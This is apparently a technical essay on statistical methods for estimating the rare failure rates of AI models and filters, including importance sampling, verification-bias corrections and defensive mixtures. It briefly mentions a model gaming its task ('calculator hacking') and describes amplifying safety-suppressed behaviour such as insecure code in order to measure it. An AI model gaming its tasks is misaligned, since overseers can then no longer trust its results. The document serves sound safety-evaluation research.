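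Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people and measured how well the screening test separated the sick from the healthy. When 60% of people got the definitive test, but almost none of those with low screening scores did, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When only 10% of people got it, but they were spread fairly evenly over the scores, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. An evaluator who doubles the number of tests on high-scoring prompts may therefore learn almost nothing about the miss rate, because estimating it requires testing rejected prompts and finding some failures among them.

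A study of cervical screening in India gives real figures before and after correction. Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing in a Cervical Cancer*, gave 2,331 women three screening tests. They sent a random fifth for the definitive examination whatever the results, along with every other woman who was positive on at least one test. They then corrected for verification bias by weighting, which rests on the same assumption as Begg and Greenes. These are the results for severe precancerous changes and cancer:

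| Screening test | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV DNA test | 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| Pap smear | 81.8% | 78.2% | 76.1% | 86.0% |
| Visual inspection | 36.4% | 31.6% | 76.5% | 87.5% |

The correction changed sensitivity by less than five percentage points. One likely reason is that a woman missed by one of the three tests could still reach the definitive examination through another, for example if visual inspection missed her but her HPV test was positive. The figures rest on only 11 cases, so the HPV test's 100% sensitivity is uncertain. In another HPV study, with 435 women, Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have cut the corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%.

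Refusals also weakened the Indian study. Of the 582 women called back after a positive screening result, 44% did not return, and the correction assumes that they were as likely to be ill as women with the same results who did return. Safety evaluators have an advantage here if they test some of the prompts their filter rejected, because they can run every prompt they select.

Without such tests, the correction has almost no data to work with. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a prostate study in which 403 men had three screening tests. Specificity rose and sensitivity hardly changed, but only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests had a biopsy. The Begg and Greenes formula gives the other 220 the same chance of cancer as that one man, which can only be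 0% or 100%. Since sensitivity barely moved, it must have been 0%. Day and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and repeat the standard advice to give the definitive test to a random share of people who screen negative.

### Cheap scores that rank whole models

A quick score can also stand in for a slow test of a whole model, without being used to choose prompts. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 small open models on a slow battery of adversarial tests and on a quick score, the share of plainly worded harmful requests that each model answered. The battery took about 29 minutes of computing per request, and the quick score took about a second.

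Across model families, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. Kendall's tau was 0.83, which means that the plain-request score put roughly 11 of every 12 pairs of models in the same order as the battery did. But the score understated how often models could fail. Most models answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests, while the battery succeeded far more often. Ranking the models well took at least 50 plain requests, because with fewer the safer models often scored exactly zero.

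This is much better than the result from the challenging prompts, perhaps because the task was easier. The 33 models ranged from carefully hardened ones to some that failed almost every time, while successive OpenAI releases often differed by less than a factor of two. The ranking also doesn't show how models fail, so two models with the same score could fail on different requests. Beyer and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to larger models or other adversarial tests.

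### Why a miss rate does not carry over

A filter's miss rate can change a great deal with the cut-off, the population or the reference standard. For example, *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* examined a blood test for prostate cancer, and used cases that came to light between screening rounds to correct for missed cancers. At a cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre, the correction raised the miss rate from 14% to 45%. Lowering the cut-off to 3 reduced the corrected rate to 31%. An American study that used biopsies found much higher rates at a cut-off of 4.1, with the test missing 65% of tumours in older men and 82% in men under 60 (PBS, 2003). The two studies differed in their patients and in how they found the missed cancers.

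The same caution applies to Haiku. Sharma and colleagues measured its miss rate on conversations with user feedback but then used it on about 1.5 million conversations from ordinary traffic. It passed 21.6% of the first group and only 7.35% of the second. If its miss rate was still 11.7% in ordinary traffic, allowing for the excluded conversations would raise the measured rate of disempowerment potential by about 13%. If instead flagged conversations were again 27 times as common among passed conversations as among excluded ones, Haiku missed about 32% of them, and the correction would be about 46%. Running Opus on a random sample of the roughly 1.4 million excluded conversations would show which estimate is closer.

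## Importance sampling with a filter's scores

A random spot check gives every rejected prompt the same chance of being tested, even though the filter has scored them all. An evaluator can instead use the scores to set each prompt's sampling probability, the known chance that the evaluator tests it. As in Pinterest's lottery, no prompt gets a probability of zero. A prompt tested with probability 0.02 represents 50 prompts, so a failure on it counts as 50 failures.

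### Why the weighted count is right on average

Suppose the pool contains N prompts. Let π_i be the sampling probability of prompt i, and let y_i be 1 if the target model fails on it and 0 if it does not. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, is

F = Σ y_i/π_i,

where the sum runs over the tested prompts only. F estimates the number of failures in the pool, and F/N estimates the failure rate.

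To prove that F is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if the evaluator tests prompt i and 0 otherwise. F is then the sum of I_i·y_i/π_i over the whole pool. Over many repetitions I_i averages π_i, so F averages the sum of π_i·y_i/π_i, which is the sum of y_i, the true number of failures. The proof requires every π_i to be above zero, but it holds even if the scores predict failures poorly. If the target model's answers vary from run to run, the same steps show that F averages the expected number of failures.

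Importance sampling does the same job when the evaluator draws prompts one at a time, perhaps from a generator that could produce endlessly many. The evaluator draws n prompts from a proposal q, a distribution chosen to produce more failures than the reference distribution P. Each result C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and it gets the importance weight W = P(x)/q(x). The estimate is the average of W·C over the n tests. A prompt x comes up with probability q(x) and fails with probability f(x), so W·C averages

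Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ P(x) · f(x) = p,

which is the true failure rate.

Many engineers who estimate the failure probability of structures replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation and calculate the probability from the approximation alone. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) object that the error from this substitution is hard or impossible to quantify. They use the approximation only to decide where to run the slow simulation, and then weight the results. With this method, a poor approximation requires more runs but doesn't shift the average. An evaluator who counts rejected prompts as safe makes the substitution they warn about, because the evaluator uses the filter's verdict in place of the target model's behaviour.

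### The square-root rule

Any proposal that satisfies positivity gives the right average, so the evaluator can choose the one with the smallest variance. Let U = W·C be the weighted result of one test. Its average is always p, so minimising its variance means minimising the average of U². Since C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the average of U² is Σ P(x)²·f(x)/q(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

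(Σ P(x)·√f(x))² ≤ [Σ P(x)²·f(x)/q(x)] · [Σ q(x)].

The last factor is 1 because q is a probability distribution, so no proposal can bring the average of U² below the left-hand side. A proposal proportional to P(x)·√f(x) achieves this minimum. If two prompts have the same P(x) and one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, it should get ten times the chance of being tested.

If every prompt has some chance of failing, testing prompts in proportion to f(x) itself finds many more failures than plain random sampling but is no more precise. The weight is then p/f(x), and the average of U² is exactly p, the same as under plain random sampling. Precision doesn't improve because the occasional failure on a low-risk prompt gets an enormous weight.

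If each prompt either always fails or never does, then √f(x) = f(x), and the best proposal draws only prompts that fail. Every weight then equals p, so a single test gives the exact failure rate, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Using this proposal would require already knowing which prompts fail, in which case the test would be unnecessary.

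A real filter gives each prompt only a score, and some prompts with a given score fail while others don't. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) works out how to sample in this case, using YouTube's problem of estimating what share of its videos break its rules. Random sampling was too slow because an estimate within 20% of the truth requires roughly 100 violating videos, and for the rarer kinds of violation YouTube's random samples often contained none. The best sampling probability is proportional to the square root of the failure rate among items with the same score (multiplied by P(x), if some items count for more than others).

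The running example shows how much the choice of probabilities matters. Its filter has only two scores, pass and reject, with failure rates of 1.44% and 0.029%. At the end of the second section, the evaluator tested all 50,000 passed prompts and 1% of the rest, about 59,500 tests. The table compares four ways of allocating that number of tests. When the evaluator selects each prompt independently, a failure with sampling probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of F, and the standard error is the square root of the total.

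| Design | Passed prompts tested | Rejected prompts tested | Failures found | Standard error (true number: 1,000) | Chance of testing no rejected mode C failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.95% | 5.95% | 60 | 126 | 0.2% |
| All passed prompts and 1% of the rest | 100% | 1% | 725 | 166 | 37% |
| Proportional to failure rate | 86% | 1.7% | 625 | 126 | 18% |
| Proportional to its square root | 32% | 4.6% | 245 | 86 | 1% |

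The design that finds the most failures gives the worst estimate, worse even than a random sample. It uses 50,000 tests to count failures exactly among the passed prompts, while each failure it finds in the rejected set counts as 100 failures. The square-root design puts almost three quarters of its tests into the rejected set. A random sample would need about 120,000 tests to match the square-root design's precision, so using the filter halves the number of tests needed. That saving is modest, but this filter misses 28% of failures and doesn't distinguish slightly suspicious prompts from very suspicious ones.

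### Turning scores into probabilities

The square-root rule requires the failure rate at each score, and a classifier's raw score is usually not that rate. Liu points out that developers often train classifiers on data with extra violations added, which pushes the scores up. YouTube could use past samples to estimate the share of videos at each score that broke the rules. But violations are rare at low scores, so the past sample may contain none from a group of low-scoring videos. If an evaluator sets that group's rate to zero, its sampling probability will also be zero, and later samples will never correct the mistake. The evaluator can avoid the zero by fitting a smooth curve through the rates at higher scores, but must then assume that the trend continues at lower ones.

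Unfinished reviews can also bring selection bias back after a properly weighted draw. If reviewers start with the highest scores, perhaps to remove bad videos quickly, most of the missing verdicts will belong to low-scoring videos. Dividing the weighted total by the number of finished reviews then gives the wrong violation rate. Liu corrects for this by calculating the violation rate at each score and weighting each rate by the known share of videos with that score. This works if, among videos with the same score, those with missing verdicts are as likely to be violations as the others. Liu notes that they might not be, because reviewers may take longer to confirm a violation. Safety tests of agents could have the same problem if long runs hit a time limit more often when something has gone wrong.

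### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues applied importance sampling to agents that had learned to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. A prompt in these tests is a starting condition, either the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose. The reference distribution is the one the simulator draws these conditions from.

The filter was the predictor trained on weaker versions of the agent, using episodes saved during the agent's training. Random noise, added to the agent's actions to make it explore, caused extra failures for the predictor to learn from. The predictor estimated the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise.

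This works only if weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final one fails. The predictor's estimates of relative risk must be accurate, but their overall scale doesn't matter. If every prediction is ten times too high, the proposal stays the same, because the factor of ten cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The researchers accept that the method would be insufficient for an agent whose failures look nothing like its predecessors'. Language models sometimes fail in new ways, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

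Writing g(x) for the predicted chance of failure, the procedure is:

1. Draw a starting condition x from the reference distribution.
2. Accept it with probability g(x)^α. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/g(x)^α to a running total.
4. After T runs, divide the total by T and multiply by Z, the average of g(x)^α over a large separate sample of starting conditions.

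Acceptance turns the reference distribution P(x) into the proposal P(x)·g(x)^α/Z, so the importance weight is Z/g(x)^α. Only the third step takes much compute, because the others don't run the agent. With α = 1/2, the procedure follows the square-root rule. A condition with a predicted risk of 4% then has a 20% chance of acceptance, and one with a predicted risk of 0.04% has a 2% chance, so a failure from the second gets ten times the weight of a failure from the first.

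The researchers left α adjustable because the predictor is imperfect. They suggest a larger α if the predictions are too high and a smaller one if they are too low. At α = 0 the procedure accepts everything and becomes plain random testing.

They ran each method many times and counted how often its estimate came within a factor of three of the true failure rate. To measure how quickly the predictor could find a single failure, they used it to score 1,000 starting conditions (10,000 for the humanoid), ran the riskiest, and repeated the process.

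| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of three (95% confidence), random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes for the same estimate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are averages for the median of five agents. The predictor cut the number of tests needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 in driving and about 3,000 for the humanoid, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The reduction was smaller for estimation because estimating a rate requires testing across all the conditions that might cause a failure, not just the riskiest one. It was still large enough to help the researchers choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid, most of which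 random testing couldn't distinguish. The version they picked using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence of good coverage, meaning that the proposal gives every kind of failure a realistic chance of appearing. They argue that if the predictor had caused some failing conditions to be tested too rarely, the huge weights on those conditions would have made the estimates erratic. The argument is sound for failures that make up much of the total, but a factor of three is a wide margin, and an estimator that never found 60% of the failures could still pass. The true rates in the comparison came from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, with reported accuracies of about 5% and 20% respectively. A failure mode like C in the running example, which accounts for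 a tenth of all failures, could have been missing from the humanoid estimates without anyone noticing.

The researchers warn that if the predictor underestimates the risk of certain conditions, a limited sample will often give too low a failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the estimate can collapse even while the proposal produces more failures. The problem was less likely in the researchers' experiments because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and because they built the humanoid's predictor to assign higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data.

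They also suggest running plain random tests in parallel. The evaluator reports the random estimate if these tests find at least several failures, and the weighted estimate otherwise. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects against a bad predictor when failures are common enough for random tests to find, but when they are rarer, the evaluator has only the weighted estimate and no check on it. Choosing between the estimates after seeing the results also introduces a small bias, since random tests are more likely to find several failures when they happen to overstate the failure rate.

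### Mixing random tests into the proposal

A neater safeguard combines the random tests and the targeted ones in a single estimate. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes drawing a share λ of the tests from the reference distribution P and the rest from the targeted proposal q. Every test then gets the weight

P(x) / [λ·P(x) + (1 − λ)·q(x)],

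which can never exceed 1/λ. If λ is 0.1, no failure counts more than ten times as much as it would in a random sample, however badly the filter misjudged it. Hesterberg generally uses values between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when the targeted proposal is less trustworthy.

In his example, the task is to estimate a 1% tail probability of a normal distribution from 40 draws. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 2.475 with random sampling and 0.068 with a well-chosen proposal. Drawing a tenth of the sample from the reference distribution raised the proposal's error only to 0.075, and drawing half raised it to 0.13. This protection added little error compared with the gain over random sampling because the proposal was so much better to begin with.

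The same example shows the danger of using one sample for several estimates. The well-chosen proposal reduced the variance of the tail estimate by a factor of 37 but increased the variance of an estimate of the distribution's mean by a factor of 1,433. An evaluator could have a similar problem after drawing prompts likely to produce extremist content and then using the same sample to estimate how often the model lies about its tools. A defensive mixture limits such increases in variance because the random part of the sample is equally useful for every estimate.

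Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a defensive mixture to test language models. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when a particular fraction was 2/7. They learned a proposal from the failures they found, drew new versions from the updated mixture, and repeated the process. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model runs as their method to reach the same precision.

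The saving was much smaller elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, it was a factor of 3.7 with a majority vote over four answers and 16.4 with a vote over 16. A larger vote removes accidental errors and leaves the failures that depend on the prompt, which are the only ones a proposal over prompts can target. The researchers tested small models on problems with known answers, and they left out model-problem pairs with too few failures for reliable estimates. Safety failures in free conversation have no short list of names and numbers to search, so savings this large may be hard to repeat there.

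### Pinterest's daily measurement

The system at Pinterest shows that weighted sampling can work as a routine. Dobi and colleagues report that it has run every day for over a year, across several policy areas. Each item on the site gets the weight

w = views^ν · (score^γ + ε),

and its chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponent ν controls how strongly views count, γ controls how strongly the score counts, and ε is a floor that keeps the weight of every viewed item above zero. In production both exponents are 1. The reference distribution is proportional to views, so γ plays the part of α in the procedure of Uesato and colleagues.

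To draw m items from a stream too long to store, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with higher weights are more likely to be kept. A language model, whose mistakes are covered in a later section, then labels the selected items. Typical samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

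The 6- to 11-fold rise in violations from using the scores overstates the saving in labels, because the violations no longer count equally in the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the share of violations rose nearly fourfold, from 0.5% to 1.9%, and the confidence interval became about 46% narrower. Random sampling would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to produce an interval that narrow.

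In the same simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the estimates less precise. With 10,000 draws from 300,000 items, raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate.

The best exponent was not 1/2 because the square-root rule applies to the probability of a violation, and the score in this simulation is not a probability. Dobi and colleagues drew the scores from distributions that imply that the odds of a violation grow as [score/(1 − score)]^4.5. At low scores, the square root of the violation rate therefore grows roughly as the score to the power 2.25, close to the exponent of 2 that did best. Another filter would have a different best exponent, and an evaluator can find it only by checking how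 the failure rate changes with the score.

### Effective sample size

Dobi and colleagues use the effective sample size to watch for extreme weights. It is meant to be the number of equally weighted tests that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is now the weight of test i in the estimate. If all m weights are equal, the result is m. If one weight dwarfs the others, the result is close to 1, however large the sample. In the Pinterest simulation, the effective sample size was 43% of the actual sample at γ = 1, 8% at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4, so 10,000 labels ended up with the weight of about 100.

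The formula depends only on the weights, not on the failures, so it can mislead an evaluator who uses it to choose a design. For the 59,500 tests in the running example, it gives 59,500 for the random sample and about 47,800 for the square-root design. The random sample scores higher even though its standard error is almost 50% larger, because the formula accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more failures. The formula is more useful as a warning that a few tests have most of the weight, as when it gives only about 10,500 for the design that tests all passed prompts and 1% of the rest.

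Precision can also fall without a drop in the effective sample size. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, the effective sample size rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the sample, even though the confidence interval widened. The interval widened because they found fewer violations, and the formula for effective sample size doesn't use that number. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations alongside the effective sample size.

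### What the drift simulation left out

That test of less accurate scores found almost no bias, but it didn't include a cluster of violations with near-zero scores, like mode C. Dobi and colleagues drew the scores of all violations from one smooth distribution and made the filter worse by shifting the whole distribution. Even in the most severe version, the average violation scored 0.5, and only about 0.3% of violations would score below 0.05, which is about four of the roughly 1,500 in the simulated population.

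Suppose a tenth of the 1,500 violations in the simulation score 0.001, and ignore differences in views. With γ = 1, a daily sample of 10,000 would include one of these 150 items about once in 40 days. On the other days, the estimate would typically be about 10% too low. On the day one appeared, it would count as about 6,000 violations, and the estimate would jump to nearly five times the true rate. The estimator would still be unbiased, but this only means that its average over many years would be correct.

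If those items scored exactly zero, only the floor ε would give them any chance of selection. In the simulation ε was one in a million, so one of the 150 would appear about once in 40,000 days. Dobi and colleagues drew 500 samples for each condition. If the data had included such a cluster, those samples would almost certainly have contained none of its items, and the simulation would have shown a bias of about −10%, even though the estimator is unbiased in theory. The published result therefore supports weighted sampling when a filter loses accuracy on every kind of violation, as it might with age, but it is not evidence about a filter that misses one kind entirely.

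An evaluator can protect against this by choosing a larger floor. With γ = 1, adding ε to every score has exactly the same effect as a defensive mixture with

λ = ε / (average score + ε).

The average score in the simulation was about 0.2, so a floor of one in a million corresponds to a λ of about 0.000005, far below Hesterberg's 0.1 to 0.5. Pinterest advises setting ε below the lowest observed score, which keeps items eligible but gives low-scoring ones hardly any chance of being sampled. Raising λ to 0.1 would require a floor of about 0.023. The sample would then include one of the 150 hidden violations every other day on average, and each one sampled would count as about 300 violations instead of thousands or millions.

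When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it compares estimates based on the old and new scores, and sometimes adds a sample drawn by views alone. Such a sample could reveal a blind spot, but comparing its violation rate with the score-based estimate on a single day would be a weak test. A random sample of 10,000 from the simulated population would contain about 50 violations, giving a standard error of about 14% of the estimated rate, so a 10% shortfall would be hard to detect. The scores of those 50 violations would be more informative, because about five would be near zero, where the filter had predicted almost no violations.

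## When reweighting misses a kind of failure without warning

A weighted estimate can be far too low even when every prompt has a known, positive chance of being tested. Suppose the evaluator in the running example can run 10,000 tests and uses 9,000 on passed prompts and 1,000 on rejected ones, choosing at random within each group. (The next section covers better ways to divide the tests.) Each failure found among the passed prompts then counts as 50,000/9,000, or about 5.6 failures, and each failure found among the rejected prompts counts as 950.

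The passed prompts produce about 130 failures. The 1,000 rejected prompts produce 0.29 on average, so about three runs in four find none. The reported rate depends almost entirely on that small number:

| Failures found among rejected prompts | Share of runs | Typical estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.072% | 0.060% to 0.085% |
| 1 | 22% | 0.167% | 0% to 0.354% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.262% | 0% to 0.525% |

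The true rate is 0.1%, and the estimates average 0.1% over many runs, consistent with the unbiasedness proof. But an evaluator normally has only one run, and most single runs give an estimate that is 28% too low, while a minority give one that is much too high.

The interval in the first row is the main danger because it excludes the true rate. Most runs are of this kind, so a 95% interval contains the true rate in only about one run in four. The evaluator calculates the standard error from the results, and 1,000 rejected prompts without a failure show no variation, so the calculated standard error is only about 0.006 percentage points. Estimates from this design vary by about 0.052 percentage points across runs.

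Applying the 3/ε rule to the rejected prompts avoids this mistake. A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in the rejected set, so the rate for the whole pool could be as high as about 0.36%. That range is wide for 10,000 tests, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty.

The 1,000 tests of rejected prompts help. Model Y fails twice as often as X, but mostly in mode C. When the evaluator tested only passed prompts, Y always looked safer than X. With this design and a separate sample for each model, Y still looks safer in about a quarter of comparisons.

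### A theorem on missed regions

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the same thing can happen in importance sampling generally. They had self-driving cars in mind, but their example uses only a single number, X, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The evaluator knows only about the first region, so they draw from a normal distribution centred on γ and reweight the results. The estimate is unbiased because this distribution can produce any number.

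With γ = 3 and k = 1, each region has a probability of 0.135%, so the true failure rate is 0.27%. Only about one in a billion draws from the proposal lands below −3. In practice, every run of 10,000 draws therefore gives about 0.135%, half the true rate, with a calculated standard error of only about 2% of the estimate. If a draw landed in the second region, its weight would be at least 729,000, and the estimated "probability" would jump to more than 70. The true standard error, which accounts for such runs, is about 236 times the failure rate.

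The theorem shows that as γ grows and failures become rarer, the true variance grows exponentially relative to the square of the failure rate. But unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the estimate is almost always close to the probability of the first region alone, and the variance calculated from the sample stays modest.

The missed region can also be the larger one. With γ = 3 and k = 2/3, the second region starts at −2 and has a probability of about 2.3%. The estimate is still 0.135%, now 18 times too low, and only about one draw in 3.5 million would reach the second region. Neglected failures make estimates erratic only if draws occasionally reach them. If draws almost never do, the estimates are steady but wrong, so the steady estimates that reassured Uesato and colleagues are weak evidence of good coverage.

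A longer version of the work, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, includes an experiment with two input variables and two failure regions. The researchers used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a proposal to fit the failures found so far. When the proposal could have only one peak, it settled on one region and its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, yet the error calculated from the sample was usually under 5%. A proposal with two peaks gave good estimates, but an evaluator has to know that two peaks are needed.

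### A conservative upper bound

Since a small error in the proposal can hide a large error in the estimate, Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead. Their method assumes that failures are monotone: if a scenario causes a failure, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects. It follows that any scenario no more extreme than a known safe one is also safe. The procedure is:

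1. Run a first batch of tests and record which scenarios are safe.
2. Mark as safe every scenario that is no more extreme than one of these.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe scenarios from failures, then move its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the marked area.
4. Treat all other scenarios as failures and estimate their total probability by importance sampling, with a separate peak in the proposal for each locally most likely failure.

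The fourth step avoids the problem of unknown regions because the evaluator knows the exact boundary of the enlarged failure set and can search it for every peak. The result may be too high, but it is unlikely to be much too low. If the neural network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid. In the experiment with two regions, the upper bounds stayed above the true probability. The third step was important for precision, because a version that skipped it and used the jagged edge of the marked area gave bounds up to 100 times higher.

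Language models don't satisfy the main assumption, monotonicity. Prompts have no natural scale on which one is more extreme than another in all respects, and a model may refuse a blunt request for something dangerous but answer a mild one. A safe answer to one prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model will answer any other prompt safely. A bound of this kind would have to count nearly every untested prompt in the rejected set as a failure, giving an upper limit of about 95% in the running example. The guarantee also requires an input distribution with a known formula and light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly.

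### When a missed region is too small to matter

Bai, Huang and colleagues, who all worked on the theorem, argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) that missing a region is often harmless. In the example with γ = 3, let k be 2. The second region then starts at −6 and contains less than a millionth of the total failure probability. The estimator is still terrible by the usual standard, since its true standard error with 10,000 draws is about 25 times the failure rate. But all of that error comes from a region that the proposal would reach about once in 10^19 draws, so anyone who ran the test would get an excellent estimate.

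They therefore suggest judging an estimator by whether it is probably close to the truth at a practical sample size. They prove that an estimator meets this standard when three conditions hold: the regions the proposal covers contain nearly all of the failure probability, the estimate for those regions is precise, and the sample is small enough that it probably won't hit any other region. If the covered regions contain only a share c of the failure probability, the estimate can be too low by a fraction 1 − c.

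Their experiments support this. In one, they estimated how often a ten-step random walk rises above a threshold. This event has ten regions, one for each step at which the walk might be above the threshold. In the rarest case, a proposal aimed at the most likely region gave an estimate of (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10^−8. Including all ten regions gave 9.23 × 10^−8, with an interval more than twice as wide. In another experiment, they estimated how often random noise would make a small neural network misclassify a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 regions took a week of computing, but proposals that used from 1 to 41 of them gave nearly the same estimate. It agreed with plain random sampling wherever that was feasible.

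The argument works for these problems because the most likely way to fail becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the others as failures get rarer. Nothing guarantees that this holds for filters, which may miss a failure mode, however common it is, because their training data came from older models or another language. In the running example, the rejected set contains 28% of model X's failures and 86% of model Y's. Missing 28% may be tolerable if the evaluator only wants the right order of magnitude, but the estimate for Y would be too low by a factor of seven. Bai and colleagues themselves warn that the method can underestimate, and recommend the older standard where finding every region is practical.

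### Amplifying a model's rare failures

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the clearest measurements of this problem in a language model. They study fixed prompts, so only the answers are random. For example, they estimate how often the model writes insecure code when given one coding task. The proposal is a modified model that writes bad answers more often, but it can miss a kind of bad answer.

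The method needs two versions of a model, M from before some safety training and N from after it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token u, given the text h so far. The difference

d(u|h) = log p_M(u|h) − log p_N(u|h)

measures how far the training pushed that token down. An amplified model is then defined by

log p_α(u|h) = log p_M(u|h) + α·d(u|h) − log Z_α(h),

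where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N and setting it to 0 gives M. A positive α reverses the training and keeps going past the starting point, so the failures that training suppressed become common.

In one test case, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens and always takes the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality check, because the check's running time can leak information. A sample of 2,000 answers from either M or N usually contains no such failure. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

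To choose α, the researchers measure how far the amplified model's answers have moved from M's at various settings, which requires generating answers but not grading them. They then grade a single batch of 1,024 answers and use it for two estimates. The first uses importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability under M or N divided by its probability under the amplified model.

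The second, score extrapolation, assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is a straight line in α. A line needs a height and a slope. The batch's failure rate gives the height, and the researchers show that the slope can come from the same batch. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so

d log P(α)/dα = the average, over failing answers, of d log p_α(answer)/dα.

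The average is of each answer's score, which is the rate at which its log-probability changes with α. The score can be computed directly from the two models' token probabilities. If 12% of answers failed at α = 4.5 and their average score were 1.5, the estimate for N would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

The researchers compared both estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, where a target is one version of a model on one task. Extrapolation came within a factor of three for 37 of them. On 29 targets that required only a short expression, both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.35. Reweighting was slightly more consistent on these targets, probably because each of their tasks has essentially one way to fail.

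The other 12 targets required whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For each of these, the researchers calculated coverage, here meaning the share of the failures in the direct count whose program also turned up among the amplified failures. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect:

| Coverage | Failures per 100,000 answers | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
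|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.00 | 10 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.61 | 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 0.82 | 1,400 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| 0.90 | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.94 | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | 430 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| 0.97 | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 2,900 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 1.00 | 720 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 810 | 1.52 | 1.05 |

Extrapolation was closer for all five targets with coverage below 0.9, and reweighting was closer for the other seven. In the first row, the amplified batch contained 309 failures, but none matched any of the 21 failures in the direct count, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling the results, and they point out that such intervals cannot account for a kind of failure that is absent from the batch.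 In the second row, one rare failure happened to appear, and its weight pushed the estimate up to 11 times the direct count. The running example shows the same overestimate on a smaller scale when a single rejected failure turns up.

Extrapolation doesn't need a sample of the rare failures, but it assumes that they follow the same line as the common ones. The second and third rows suggest that they may not. Both rows are for a function that reads a data file, measured at two stages of training that taught the model to use a safe file loader. In every failure found by the two direct counts, the code used the safe loader and failed the benchmark's security test only because it didn't catch an error. There was no particular reason for the training to remove such failures. Between the two stages, the extrapolated rate fell from about 9 to 1 per 100,000, while the direct count fell only from 10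 to 8. The line may have tracked the unsafe-loader failures, which were disappearing, in which case its accuracy at the earlier stage was partly luck.

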